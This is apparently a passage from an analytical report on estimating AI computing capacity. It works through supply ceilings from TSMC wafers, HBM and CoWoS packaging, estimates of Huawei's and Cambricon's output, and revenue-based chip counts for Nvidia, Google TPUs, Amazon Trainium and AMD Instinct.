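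Comparisons with other published totals can mislead. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares the March figure with China's entries in the Top500 list of supercomputers, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. The Top500 ranks machines by their measured speed in 64-bit arithmetic, and owners choose whether to enter them. Most of the 6,000-fold ratio therefore reflects differences in units and coverage, and is not evidence of hidden chips.

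A commercial estimate comes much closer. The research company IDC and the server maker Inspur expect China's intelligent computing power to reach 2,577 exaFLOP/s in 2026 (Global Times, *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, 2026). The official figure had already passed that level in September and was growing at 146% a year, compared with the 88% that IDC projects.

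### Other governments

No other major government appears to publish a comparable national total. Some publish figures for the compute they fund. Britain has set a target of 420 exaFLOP/s for its public AI research computers by 2030, and India reports the number of GPUs available through its subsidised national scheme. Neither figure covers the chips that private companies own.

Even the Federal Reserve relies on a private database to estimate US compute. Its paper *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* adds up the known AI clusters in Epoch AI's data and finds 1,401 exaFLOP/s in the United States and 359 in China in July 2025. The data cover an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity, and the Federal Reserve staff treat the Chinese figure as a lower bound. That figure is less than half of China's own total for June 2025, if both are measured in 16-bit arithmetic.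 The US figure also omits every cluster that Epoch AI has not found, so it cannot replace an official declaration.

### Reasons to overstate and to understate

A developer that is raising money benefits from declaring a lot of compute, because it then looks able to keep up with its rivals. A large figure may also help it recruit researchers or sign up customers. Exaggerating plans is safer than exaggerating existing capacity, because plans can fail for many innocent reasons and US securities law gives listed companies broad protection for forecasts that carry suitable warnings.

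Legal thresholds, by contrast, give developers a reason to report too little compute. A developer whose model is close to 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations can avoid extra duties by choosing a low estimate or leaving out part of the training, such as later fine-tuning. California's law rules out that omission by counting fine-tuning. No treaty currently limits AI compute, but one that did would give governments a similar reason to underreport. A developer may also stay silent to keep its competitors from learning how much compute it has.

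China has reasons both to overstate and to understate its compute. A government plan translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, aimed for more than 300 exaFLOP/s of total computing power by 2025, 35% of it for AI. The 2030 target for AI computing is 9,800 exaFLOP/s on the newer scale. Officials who must meet such targets have reason to count half-empty centres at full capacity, much as local officials judged on growth had reason to inflate coal use. CAICT also ranks provinces by a computing power index, which may add to the pressure to overstate capacity.

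However, the US government could take a high total as evidence that chips are getting past its export controls, and tighten the controls in response. Companies with smuggled chips also have reasons to keep those chips out of official statistics.

These motives affect how an auditor should interpret a gap between declared compute and the chip balance. If China's declared total is higher than the balance, officials may have inflated the total, or the balance may have missed smuggled chips. China could answer a charge of exaggeration by showing where the extra chips are, but doing so might reveal chips that the United States had banned from export to China.

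## Bounding chip output from wafers, packaging and memory

The supply of silicon, memory and packaging limits how many AI chips can be made, so analysts can use records from the chip industry's suppliers to estimate an upper bound.

Production has three steps. First, a foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs) prints circuits onto round silicon wafers 300 mm across and cuts them into rectangular dies. Taiwan's TSMC does this for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips. Some dies have defects, and the share that work is called the yield. Meanwhile, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies. Finally, TSMC mounts the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, in a packaging process called CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). The wiring layers also come from 300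 mm wafers, so the industry measures packaging capacity in wafers per month.

Each input has its own ceiling:

logic ceiling = logic wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per chip

packaging ceiling = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

memory ceiling = memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip

A failed package wastes the good dies and memory inside it, so an auditor should multiply the logic and memory ceilings by the packaging yield too. Every chip needs logic dies, memory and packaging, so the lowest of the three ceilings limits output.

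### Estimating the supply of each input

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents a dataset of these inputs for each quarter of 2024 and 2025. TSMC reports how much of its wafer revenue comes from each process node, a generation of manufacturing technology named after a length in nanometres (nm). Epoch AI divides that revenue by an estimated price per wafer to estimate the number of wafers. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers, or about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. Plausible prices range from $17,000 to $22,000, giving 364,000 to 471,000 wafers. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000. Epoch AI's figures were 4 to 13% above SemiAnalysis's in every quarter of 2025, perhaps because TSMC's average price was higher than $20,000.

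TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity. Analysts estimate it was 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later, and Epoch AI assumes steady growth in between. Using the midpoints of those ranges, this gives about 645,000 wafers for 2025. For memory, Epoch AI divides a supplier's HBM revenue by its estimated market share to estimate the size of the whole market, then checks the results against Micron's statement that the market was worth $35 billion in 2025.

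The logic figure is the best evidence of the three because it starts from TSMC's published accounts. The packaging figure depends on analysts' reports, and the quarterly memory figures depend on one research firm's estimates of market share.

### A worked example

The table below assumes that the whole industry made only Nvidia's B300 in 2025, which was Nvidia's main chip by the end of that year. The supply figures and the 288 GB of memory per chip come from Epoch AI. The HBM price of $15 per GB is the middle of Epoch AI's $10 to $20 range. The 60% die yield is within the usual range of 50 to 85%. The numbers of dies and packages per wafer are rough estimates based on their sizes. All three rows assume a packaging yield of 95%.

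| Input | Supply in 2025 | Assumptions | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 2.17 million TSMC 5 nm-class wafers | 60 dies per wafer, 60% yield, two dies per chip | 37 million B300s |
| Packaging | 645,000 wafers | 16 packages per wafer | 9.8 million B300s |
| Memory | $35 billion | 288 GB per chip at $15 per GB | 7.7 million B300s |

Memory is the limit here, but only narrowly. At $10 per GB, the same $35 billion would buy enough memory for 11.5 million B300s, and packaging would become the limit. As with the cap on operations, an indisputable ceiling requires the most generous plausible value for every input. The ceiling also depends on the chip. The older H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the same supply would be enough for about twice as many H200s as B300s.

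### Which input ran short

Epoch AI estimates how much of the supply the four designers used by multiplying its own estimates of their chip sales by the inputs each chip needs. It then assigns those inputs to earlier dates, assuming that TSMC finished the logic wafer about 10 weeks before the chip was sold and started packaging about eight weeks before. It therefore counts two-thirds of the packaging and memory for one quarter's sales towards the previous quarter.

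Unsold chips also used wafers, packaging and memory. In January 2026, Nvidia held inventory worth $21.4 billion. Accountants value inventory at its manufacturing cost, so Epoch AI converts the GPU share into a number of chips using an estimated production cost for each model. For an H200 that cost is $3,480, far below the selling price, so a billion dollars of inventory represents many more chips than a billion dollars of sales. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably intended for China. Epoch AI adds 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that Nvidia wrote off when the United States stopped their export in April 2025.

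On this basis, the four designers used about 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and only 10% of advanced logic wafers. A separate analysis by Epoch AI gives over 90% for both HBM and packaging and about 12% for logic. Most of the difference is probably due to timing, because the separate analysis assumes logic wafers are ready 16 weeks before a sale. It therefore compares 2025's chips with an earlier, smaller supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million logic wafers instead of 3.8 million.

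Packaging was the tightest input at first. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next, but only 83 to 86% after TSMC added capacity. Memory then became scarce as chips with more of it went into production, and the designers' share of HBM reached 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Logic was easier to obtain because phone and computer makers use the same wafers, and AI chip designers could outbid them. Epoch AI expects logic supply to tighten as new AI chips move to the 3 nm process.

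These figures also matter for export policy. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that US policy on H200 exports to China requires evidence that the sales will not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers. The 700,000 H200s in Nvidia's inventory contain as much memory as about 340,000 B300s.

### Why the shares cannot confirm the sales

Citing the 90% share of memory as evidence for Epoch AI's sales estimates would be circular, because Epoch AI calculated the share from those estimates. Only the supply totals are independent evidence. If Nvidia had made half a million more chips than Epoch AI thinks, the calculated share would be too low, and the memory in those extra chips would be counted under "Other", the row for all supply that the four designers do not account for.

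Those totals can still expose an overestimate. If the designers' calculated use exceeded world supply, something in the sales figures, chip specifications or supply estimates would have to be wrong. For 2025 as a whole, Epoch AI puts the probability that calculated use exceeded supply at about 0% for packaging and 5% for memory. Quarterly comparisons are less reliable because a small timing error can shift a large amount of demand from one quarter to the next.

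The unattributed memory supply also limits how many chips could be missing from the count. It was about 10% of the memory market in 2025, or $3.5 billion, enough for roughly 770,000 B300s on the assumptions above. Some of it must have gone to designers outside the dataset, such as Meta and Microsoft, which leaves less for hidden output. But if Epoch AI has overestimated the four designers' sales, the unattributed supply was larger.

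J.P. Morgan's estimates of packaging wafer use mostly agree with Epoch AI's. J.P. Morgan estimates that Nvidia used 192,000 wafers in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 187,000. For Google's chips in 2025, it estimates 96,000 wafers, compared with Epoch AI's 81,000, but its figure is for Google's supplier Broadcom and may include chips for other customers. J.P. Morgan does not publish its method, so an auditor cannot tell whether it used different evidence or the same revenue figures as Epoch AI.

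The "Other" row already reflects one large flow. It rose to $2.65 billion, 36% of the world's HBM, in the last quarter of 2024, then fell to about $940 million the next quarter. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung sent about 7 million stacks to China in December 2024, just before US export controls took effect, and Epoch AI values them at $1.3 to $1.7 billion.

### Processor dies for Huawei

Components matter more as evidence in China because Huawei, the country's largest AI chip designer, does not publish sales figures for its Ascend chips. Its main models in 2024 and 2025 were the 910B, with one processor die, and the more powerful 910C, with two. The Chinese foundry SMIC made some of these dies, but Huawei also obtained many from TSMC in violation of US export controls. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put the number of TSMC dies at more than 2.9 million in *Huawei Ascend Production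 Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report.

Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through an intermediary, Sophgo. In ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis also mentioned more than $500 million but said he had not been able to validate the figure. A $500 million purchase is at least compatible with 2.9 million dies. At $10,000 per wafer, it would have bought 50,000 wafers, so 2.9 million dies would mean 58 working dies per wafer. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size (about 665 mm²), so the yield would have been a plausible 73%.

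SemiAnalysis calculated that these 2.9 million TSMC dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, assuming no packaging losses. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those chips contain about 2.0 million dies. At the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes for Huawei, making them would have taken about 2.5 million, so TSMC's dies alone could have covered both years.

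SMIC's own output is harder to estimate because its yields are low and uncertain. Defects are scattered across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. If they fall at random,

die yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

For example, Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for one of Huawei's phone chips, which measures 137 mm². At the same defect rate, an 800 mm² die would yield only 12%. The formula gives 18% for the 910C's dies and 35% for the 400 mm² dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, about 140, so the number of good dies per wafer rises from about 14 to about 50. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei made them smaller.

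Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025. At a 20% yield, that would give 8.6 million dies of the 910C's size in a year, enough for over 4 million chips if SMIC stopped making phone processors. In practice, SMIC used only a small part of this capacity for Ascend chips.

The same arithmetic can be used to find mistakes in published work. Patel and colleagues write that SMIC would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to make "millions of Ascend die per month". At 80 dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers would give only 1.6 million dies a month even if every die worked. They may have meant millions per year.

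### Memory for Huawei

Memory has been a much tighter limit. The United States announced controls on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese firms stockpiled 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

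Epoch AI uses the same 13 million stacks to estimate what Huawei had left for 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the memory and that 80% of packages worked.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory stockpiled in China | 13 million stacks × 16 GB | 208 million GB |
| Huawei's share | 208 million × 80% | 166.4 million GB |
| Used by the end of 2025 | (300,000 910Bs × 64 GB + 610,000 910Cs × 128 GB) ÷ 80% | 121.6 million GB |
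| Left for 2026 | 166.4 million − 121.6 million | 44.8 million GB |
| Further 910Cs possible | 44.8 million × 80% ÷ 128 GB | 280,000 |

With these two assumptions, the original stockpile would have been enough for about 1.04 million 910Cs, not 1.6 million. Both firms start from the same number of stacks, so most of the difference between their ceilings comes from packaging losses and other buyers.

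Epoch AI adds another 150,000 910Cs to account for memory smuggled in 2025. It bases this estimate, which it calls highly speculative, on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

China's domestic HBM supply is small but growing. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, the country's leading memory maker, to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and the smaller XMC will supply enough for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, the version of the 950 that uses HBM. The chip counts are similar partly by coincidence, because Epoch AI assumes four stacks per 950DT, while a 910C needs eight. Epoch AI also treats forecasts of CXMT's capacity as year-end rates and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. Together, these two choices cut its 2026 estimate by three quarters.

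Patel and colleagues concluded that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign memory. Epoch AI's later estimate is 1.5 million, half of them 950PRs, which need no HBM. The 950PR is a version of the 950 that probably uses a slower type of memory, similar to that in phones. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models. But Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model processes its prompt, where memory speed matters less.

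The *Wall Street Journal* also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. This is limited support for Epoch AI's total, because the 750,000 950PRs in that total also come from a press report of Huawei's plans.

### Why estimates of Huawei's output differ

Besides SemiAnalysis, Epoch AI collects estimates from the brokerage Bernstein, the Chinese news site 36Kr, Bloomberg, the *Financial Times* and the US Commerce Department.

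| Source | Ascends in 2024 | Ascends in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs |
| Epoch AI | 450,000 | 800,000, including 600,000 910Cs |
| Bernstein | 450,000 (910B only) | 700,000, including 350,000 910Cs |
| 36Kr | 400,000 (910B only) | – |
| Financial Times | 200,000 (910B only) | – |
| Bloomberg | – | 300,000 (910C only) |
| US Commerce Department | – | 200,000 |

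The top two rows are not independent, because Epoch AI chose a figure for the 910C close to SemiAnalysis's. It did so because SemiAnalysis published more detail and knows the industry well. Bernstein's total for 2025 is only 13% below SemiAnalysis's, but it includes far fewer 910Cs, so at Epoch AI's conversion rates it comes to about 390,000 H100e, compared with about 550,000 for SemiAnalysis.

Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. This is possible if Huawei used up its TSMC dies and foreign memory first, but Patel and colleagues consider the 200,000 figure far too low.

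The chips installed in data centres give a rough lower limit on production. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one site in Inner Mongolia holds Ascends worth 81,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another holds 123,000 H100e, equivalent to about 155,000 910Cs. If Huawei made only 200,000 910Bs in 2024 and 200,000 910Cs in 2025, these two sites would hold nearly nine-tenths of the computing power of those chips. That would be surprising, though some of the chips at the sites may date from 2026. The site estimates take chip availability into account, so they may partly reflect the production estimates that an auditor would want to test.

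### Cambricon's reported units

Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer whose chips SMIC makes, is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange and publishes unit counts. Its annual report for 2025 gives 127,673 units produced and 117,436 sold, according to Epoch AI. Its inventory therefore grew by 10,237 units, a figure outsiders have to guess for most other designers.

The totals cover all of Cambricon's products, so Epoch AI subtracts an estimated 7,204 small chips for use outside data centres. That leaves about 110,000 units of the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's main AI chip. At about 0.26 H100e each, they add up to less than 30,000 H100e, about 5% of Epoch AI's figure for Huawei in the same year.

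The growth rates in the report imply that Cambricon made 25,042 units in 2024 but sold 38,943. Epoch AI attributes the difference to the small chips. However, if both figures cover every product, as Epoch AI says the 2025 totals do, both should include the small chips, and Cambricon must have sold about 13,900 units from older stock. An auditor should ask the company what each figure covers.

Bloomberg reported that Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 units in 2026. If each had 80 GB of HBM like the Siyuan 590, they would need 40 million GB, or 2.5 million stacks of the size Huawei stockpiled. That is more than the 2 million stacks Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make for all its customers, so Cambricon would need stockpiled or smuggled memory, another supplier or a design that uses less HBM.

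### Testing a claim against the ceiling

A declaration is false if it exceeds a ceiling calculated from generous assumptions, and may be false even if it doesn't. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei can make 320,000 in 2026, including 80,000 with smuggled memory, so DeepSeek's plan would take at least half of them.

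The estimate assumes 96 GB per chip, but Huawei also offers a 144 GB version. If Huawei made only that version, the same memory would supply about 213,000 chips, and DeepSeek would need three-quarters of them. The plan is possible in either case, especially as the report gives no firm date and says the schedule depends on Huawei's production. But if several developers each declared 160,000 950DTs at the end of 2026, an auditor would know that they could not all be right, without knowing which ones had the chips.

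Component data rarely show who owns the chips. Epoch AI can say only that the chips at the VNET site "possibly" belong to ByteDance. TSMC's sale to Sophgo shows that even the foundry may not know who will receive its dies.

A ceiling also fails if designers find a way around the scarce input. Huawei did this with the 950PR, and anyone counting only HBM would have missed half of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Reports suggest that Nvidia may cut the memory in its planned Rubin Ultra chip from 1 TB to as little as 192 GB, which would let it make up to five times as many chips from the same memory supply. New packaging suppliers create a similar gap, because Epoch AI's packaging total covers only TSMC. Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu have long experience of packaging chips.

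Epoch AI's logic data also exclude older process nodes. They cover only 3 and 5 nm wafers, so they omit the dies TSMC made for Huawei at 7 nm. Adding 7 nm wafers might not have revealed the sale, which was worth about $500 million. That is 1.2% of TSMC's 2024 revenue from 3 and 5 nm wafers, much less than the uncertainty in wafer prices.

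## Estimating chips sold from vendors' revenue

Wafer, memory and packaging figures cap the number of chips the industry could have made. To estimate how many it sold, analysts divide a vendor's revenue by its prices:

chips sold = revenue from AI chips ÷ average price per chip

Listed companies publish their revenue every quarter but rarely say what customers pay for a chip, so uncertainty about price causes much of the error in estimates of chips sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute estimates chip sales for each of the large designers. Nvidia sells the most chips, and its sales are the easiest to estimate.

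### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia divides its data-centre revenue into networking and compute. Networking covers the cables and switches that connect chips, so Epoch AI leaves it out. Compute has made up 80 to 85% of the total in recent years. Compute revenue comes mostly from chips and servers but includes software and cloud services, which brought in about $2 billion of roughly $100 billion in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that hardware accounts for 95 to 99% of compute revenue. Removing the cloud income also avoids some double counting, because Nvidia's cloud service runs mostly on chips that Nvidia sold to other companies and then rented back.

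Epoch AI then splits the hardware revenue among chip models. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives give partial figures on earnings calls. For example, they said the Blackwell generation made up nearly 70% of compute revenue in the quarter that ended in April 2025. Finally, Epoch AI divides each model's revenue by a price range taken from press reports and analysts' estimates.

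The example below applies a simplified version of this method to Nvidia's fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025, when compute revenue was $102.3 billion. Taking hardware as 97% of that gives $99.2 billion. Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue, all in the last quarter. The H20, its chip for China, made up about 13% of hardware revenue, or $12.9 billion. Subtracting both leaves $75.3 billion for the H100 and the H200, a version with more memory, which Epoch AI counts together as "Hopper".

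| Chip | Revenue | Price range | Central price | Chips sold | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $25,000–32,000 | $28,200 | 2.67 million (2.35–3.01 million) | 2.67 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 | 1.06 million (0.86–1.29 million) | 0.16 million |
| Blackwell | $11.0 billion | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 | 0.30 million (0.26–0.33 million) | 0.75 million |
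| Total | $99.2 billion | | | 4.0 million | 3.6 million |

Epoch AI's full model gives nearly the same result for calendar year 2024, with 2.67 million Hoppers and 0.96 million H20s. Reuters also reported that analysts estimated 2024 H20 shipments at about a million.

Varying the hardware share between 95% and 99% changes the total by only 2% in either direction, while the price range changes the Hopper count by about 12%. The split between models affects computing power more than the number of chips, since Blackwell provided 7% of the chips but 21% of the H100e.

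Some customers buy complete servers from Nvidia, which makes the average chip price harder to estimate. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s costs about 38% more than the chips alone, so dividing server revenue by the price of a bare chip would overstate the number of chips sold. The effect is probably small, because companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers. According to one 2023 article, Nvidia's own H100 servers made up 20% of its data-centre revenue, which would mean that parts other than GPUs brought in less than 10% of that revenue. Epoch AI accounts for server sales by widening its price ranges.

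### Checking the model against Nvidia's own totals

In October 2025, Jensen Huang gave sales totals at a conference in Washington, which allowed a rare test of the method. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) cites press reports of six million Blackwells shipped over the previous four quarters and four million Hoppers before them. The figures exclude China; "This is just the West," Huang said, according to CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025*. Huang counted dies, and each Blackwell chip has two, so the Blackwell figure equals three million chips.

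| Sales to October 2025, outside China | Epoch AI's model | Huang's total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4.3 million | 4 million | +7.5% |
| Blackwell chips | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |
| Both, in H100e | 10.7 million | 11.6 million | −7% |

The model overestimates the number of Hoppers and underestimates the number of Blackwells. These errors largely cancel, so the combined count is only about 2% too low, and citing only that total would make the method look more accurate than it is. The errors cancel less in H100e because each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 Hoppers.

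The model's agreement with Huang's figure of four million Hoppers is a weaker test than it appears, because Epoch AI set its price assumptions partly to fit Nvidia's disclosure. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, it found a bug in January 2026 that had made its Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than intended. Correcting the bug produced more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed.

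The estimate of Hopper revenue also matches Huang's figures less closely than the chip count does. Huang said Hopper had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 a chip. Epoch AI's split of Nvidia's accounts gives about $126 billion, or five million chips at that price. The model's estimate is 4.3 million chips because its average price is about $29,000. Server sales could explain part of the extra revenue. Sales of the L40, a cheaper data-centre GPU left out of the model, may explain another part, but one analyst forecast only $2 billion to $3 billion of these for 2023.

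Rounding could explain the difference in Hoppers, since 4.3 million rounds to four million, but it can't explain the difference in Blackwells. The model's 2.54 million Blackwell chips contain 5.1 million dies, which rounds to five million rather than Huang's six million. Even if every quarterly Blackwell estimate were at the top of its 90% interval, the total would be 2.97 million chips, just short of the three million Huang's figure implies, so the intervals are too narrow if Huang was right.

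A lower price alone would not close the gap. Dividing the roughly $100 billion the model assigns to Blackwell by three million chips gives about $33,000 each, which is the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the B200 and well below the $38,000 minimum for the newer B300. Moving revenue between generations would not be enough either, because the 300,000 surplus Hoppers represent about $8 billion, enough for roughly 200,000 of the 460,000 Blackwells in the shortfall.

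The two causes together would be enough to explain the difference. With $108 billion of revenue and three million chips, the average Blackwell would cost about $36,000, which is plausible. The model uses prices for chips in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, but some customers bought other versions, and cheaper ones could bring the average down. However, Nvidia's comments on the split between Hopper and Blackwell in 2025 were fairly specific, which limits how much revenue an analyst can shift between the two. Epoch AI leaves the difference unresolved.

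Huang also gave his totals on stage, and they were not audited. Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA’s CEO “Misspoke” About $500 Billion Revenue From Blackwell + Rubin* that Nvidia's finance team later corrected a revenue forecast from the same event. Differing definitions of a unit can mislead too. TrendForce reports that Huang expected 20 million units of the new generations, up from four million Hoppers. Counted in packages, the increase is from four million to ten million, or 2.5 times rather than five.

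Nvidia's next long-range figure was less useful for counting chips. At the company's 2026 conference, Huang forecast at least $1 trillion in revenue from 2025 through 2027, according to Nvidia's blog. An analyst would again have to guess the prices to convert that revenue into a number of chips.

### Google's TPUs

Google buys TPUs for its own use and does not disclose how many. Epoch AI therefore looks at the accounts of Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and orders them from TSMC. Broadcom reported about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year. Its executives said custom processors made up about 65% of this, or $13 billion, and networking made up the rest. Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of the custom processor revenue to Google.

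The $12 billion figure is consistent with other evidence. Broadcom's two main customers for custom processors in 2024 were Google and Meta. Meta disclosed that it spent about $987 million with Broadcom, because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Subtracting this from Broadcom's custom processor revenue leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. Google's capital spending rose by about 75% in 2025. If its TPU spending grew at the same rate, it would have reached $12 billion to $13 billion that year.

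TPUs have no market price, so Epoch AI adds up the cost of the dies, memory, packaging and other parts, then adds Broadcom's profit:

price to Google = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

For the TPU v7, a cost of about $5,000 and a margin of 60% give a price of $12,500, close to Epoch AI's median of $12,000. At a margin of 50% the price would be $10,000, and at 65% about $14,300. Outside estimates for the v7 range from $8,000 to $13,000.

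Assuming the wrong mix of models adds another error. A v6e costs about $4,100 and provides 0.93 H100e, while the older v5e costs about $2,700 and provides only 0.2, so each dollar spent on the v6e buys about three times as much computing power. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about margins and about when production moved to newer models. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5%, but its estimate of their computing power rose by 36%. An auditor could not have found that error in Broadcom's accounts, because they do not report the models separately.

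Google's share has since become harder to isolate, because an analyst now has to divide Broadcom's AI chip revenue among four customers and at least two TPU generations. That revenue reached $16.7 billion in Broadcom's third fiscal quarter of 2026, up 221% from a year earlier, according to Channel Insider's *Broadcom AI Chip Revenue Jumps 221% as Custom Silicon Challenges Nvidia* (2026). Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* describes growing shipments of TPUs for Google and Anthropic, as well as custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom also began production shipments of a new TPU, the v8i, during the quarter.

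Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. The total computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100e. The average per chip rose from about 2.1 H100e to 2.5, so part of the growth came from more powerful chips.

### Amazon's Trainium and AMD's Instinct

Amazon designs its Trainium chips in-house, and the outside firms that help with the design earn much less from them than Broadcom does from TPUs. Epoch AI at first estimated the number of Trainium2 chips mainly from data centres. It used satellite images and Amazon's statements to count about a million at two sites built for Anthropic, then scaled up that figure to include chips elsewhere. Its published estimate for 2024 and 2025 was 2.5 million, and it noted in its data table that the total was fairly certain to exceed 2 million.

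In February 2026, Amazon announced that 1.4 million chips had "landed". Epoch AI adopted this lower figure, which removed about 0.7 million H100e from its world total. The count at the two sites was still a valid minimum, but the guess about how many chips were elsewhere was too high. A calculation with explicit ranges for those guesses gives 1.3 million to 2.7 million chips, which puts Amazon's figure near the bottom of the range.

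Amazon's number also needs interpretation, because "landed" could mean delivered or running, and the announcement came five weeks after the end of the year. Epoch AI suggests an error of perhaps 10%. It has no estimate for the newer Trainium3, which Amazon released in December 2025. Estimates for Amazon's older chips in 2024 range from 200,000 to a million, but these chips are so weak that even a million would provide only about a fifth of Amazon's total computing power.

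AMD sells its Instinct chips to outside customers, as Nvidia does, but reports their revenue together with that of its server processors. AMD has said that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024 and that revenue from the main product line passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. Epoch AI estimates revenue for the other quarters from these two figures and from executives' comments. For the second quarter of 2025, it puts Instinct's share of data-centre revenue at 25 to 40%, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. Chip prices are also uncertain, and the top of the price range for the MI325X is twice the bottom.

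The split between AMD's models is doubtful even where there is outside evidence. According to Epoch AI's methodology, AMD supplied 44,500 MI300A chips for El Capitan, a US government supercomputer, mostly in the second and third quarters of 2024, and production then fell. Yet Epoch AI's table lists about 110,000 MI300As for the year, with the largest number in the fourth quarter. Other customers may have bought the rest, but a fourth-quarter peak does not fit with the fall in production.

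### Which estimates are most reliable

Epoch AI has the most confidence in its Nvidia figures and the least in its Trainium figures, which it says rely on indirect evidence. That explanation fits the old model better than the new one. Amazon's announcement makes the Trainium2 total more reliable than the estimates for TPUs or Instinct chips, although the quarterly figures remain rough. The table ranks the four chip families on that basis.

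| Rank | Chips | Best evidence | Example of the error range | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nvidia | Separate compute revenue and Huang's totals | −15% to +18% for the B300 in the third quarter of 2025 | Prices and the split between models |
| 2 | Amazon's Trainium2 | Amazon's cumulative total | About ±10% for the total at the end of 2025 | One announcement and no quarterly figures |
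| 3 | Google's TPUs | Broadcom's revenue | −23% to +26% for the v6e in the third quarter of 2025 | Estimated margins and model mix |
| 4 | AMD's Instinct | Combined revenue and occasional comments | −25% to +31% for the MI350X in the third quarter of 2025 | Instinct's share of revenue |

The Trainium2 range is a rough allowance, while the others are 90% intervals. Ranges are wider for new models, such as ±53% for the TPU v7, which had just entered production in the third quarter of 2025. Epoch AI does not base its Huawei figures on a revenue model, and it warns readers not to take those intervals too literally.

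A given error in dollars causes a larger error in estimated compute when chips cost less per H100e. A billion dollars buys about 59,000 H100e as B300s, but about 226,000 as TPU v6es. Nvidia's revenue is the best documented. Epoch AI's data for the last quarter of 2025 show about $48 billion, or 80% of total spending, going to Nvidia's chips, but those chips provided a smaller share of the computing power.

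### The world's stock of chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* combines these estimates into a world total of more than 15 million H100e. Epoch AI published the data on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At that time, Nvidia's latest accounts ran only to October 2025. The chips would draw more than 10 gigawatts, or roughly twice that with servers, cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI's methodology later gave a total of about 20 million H100e, including over 10 million sold in 2025.

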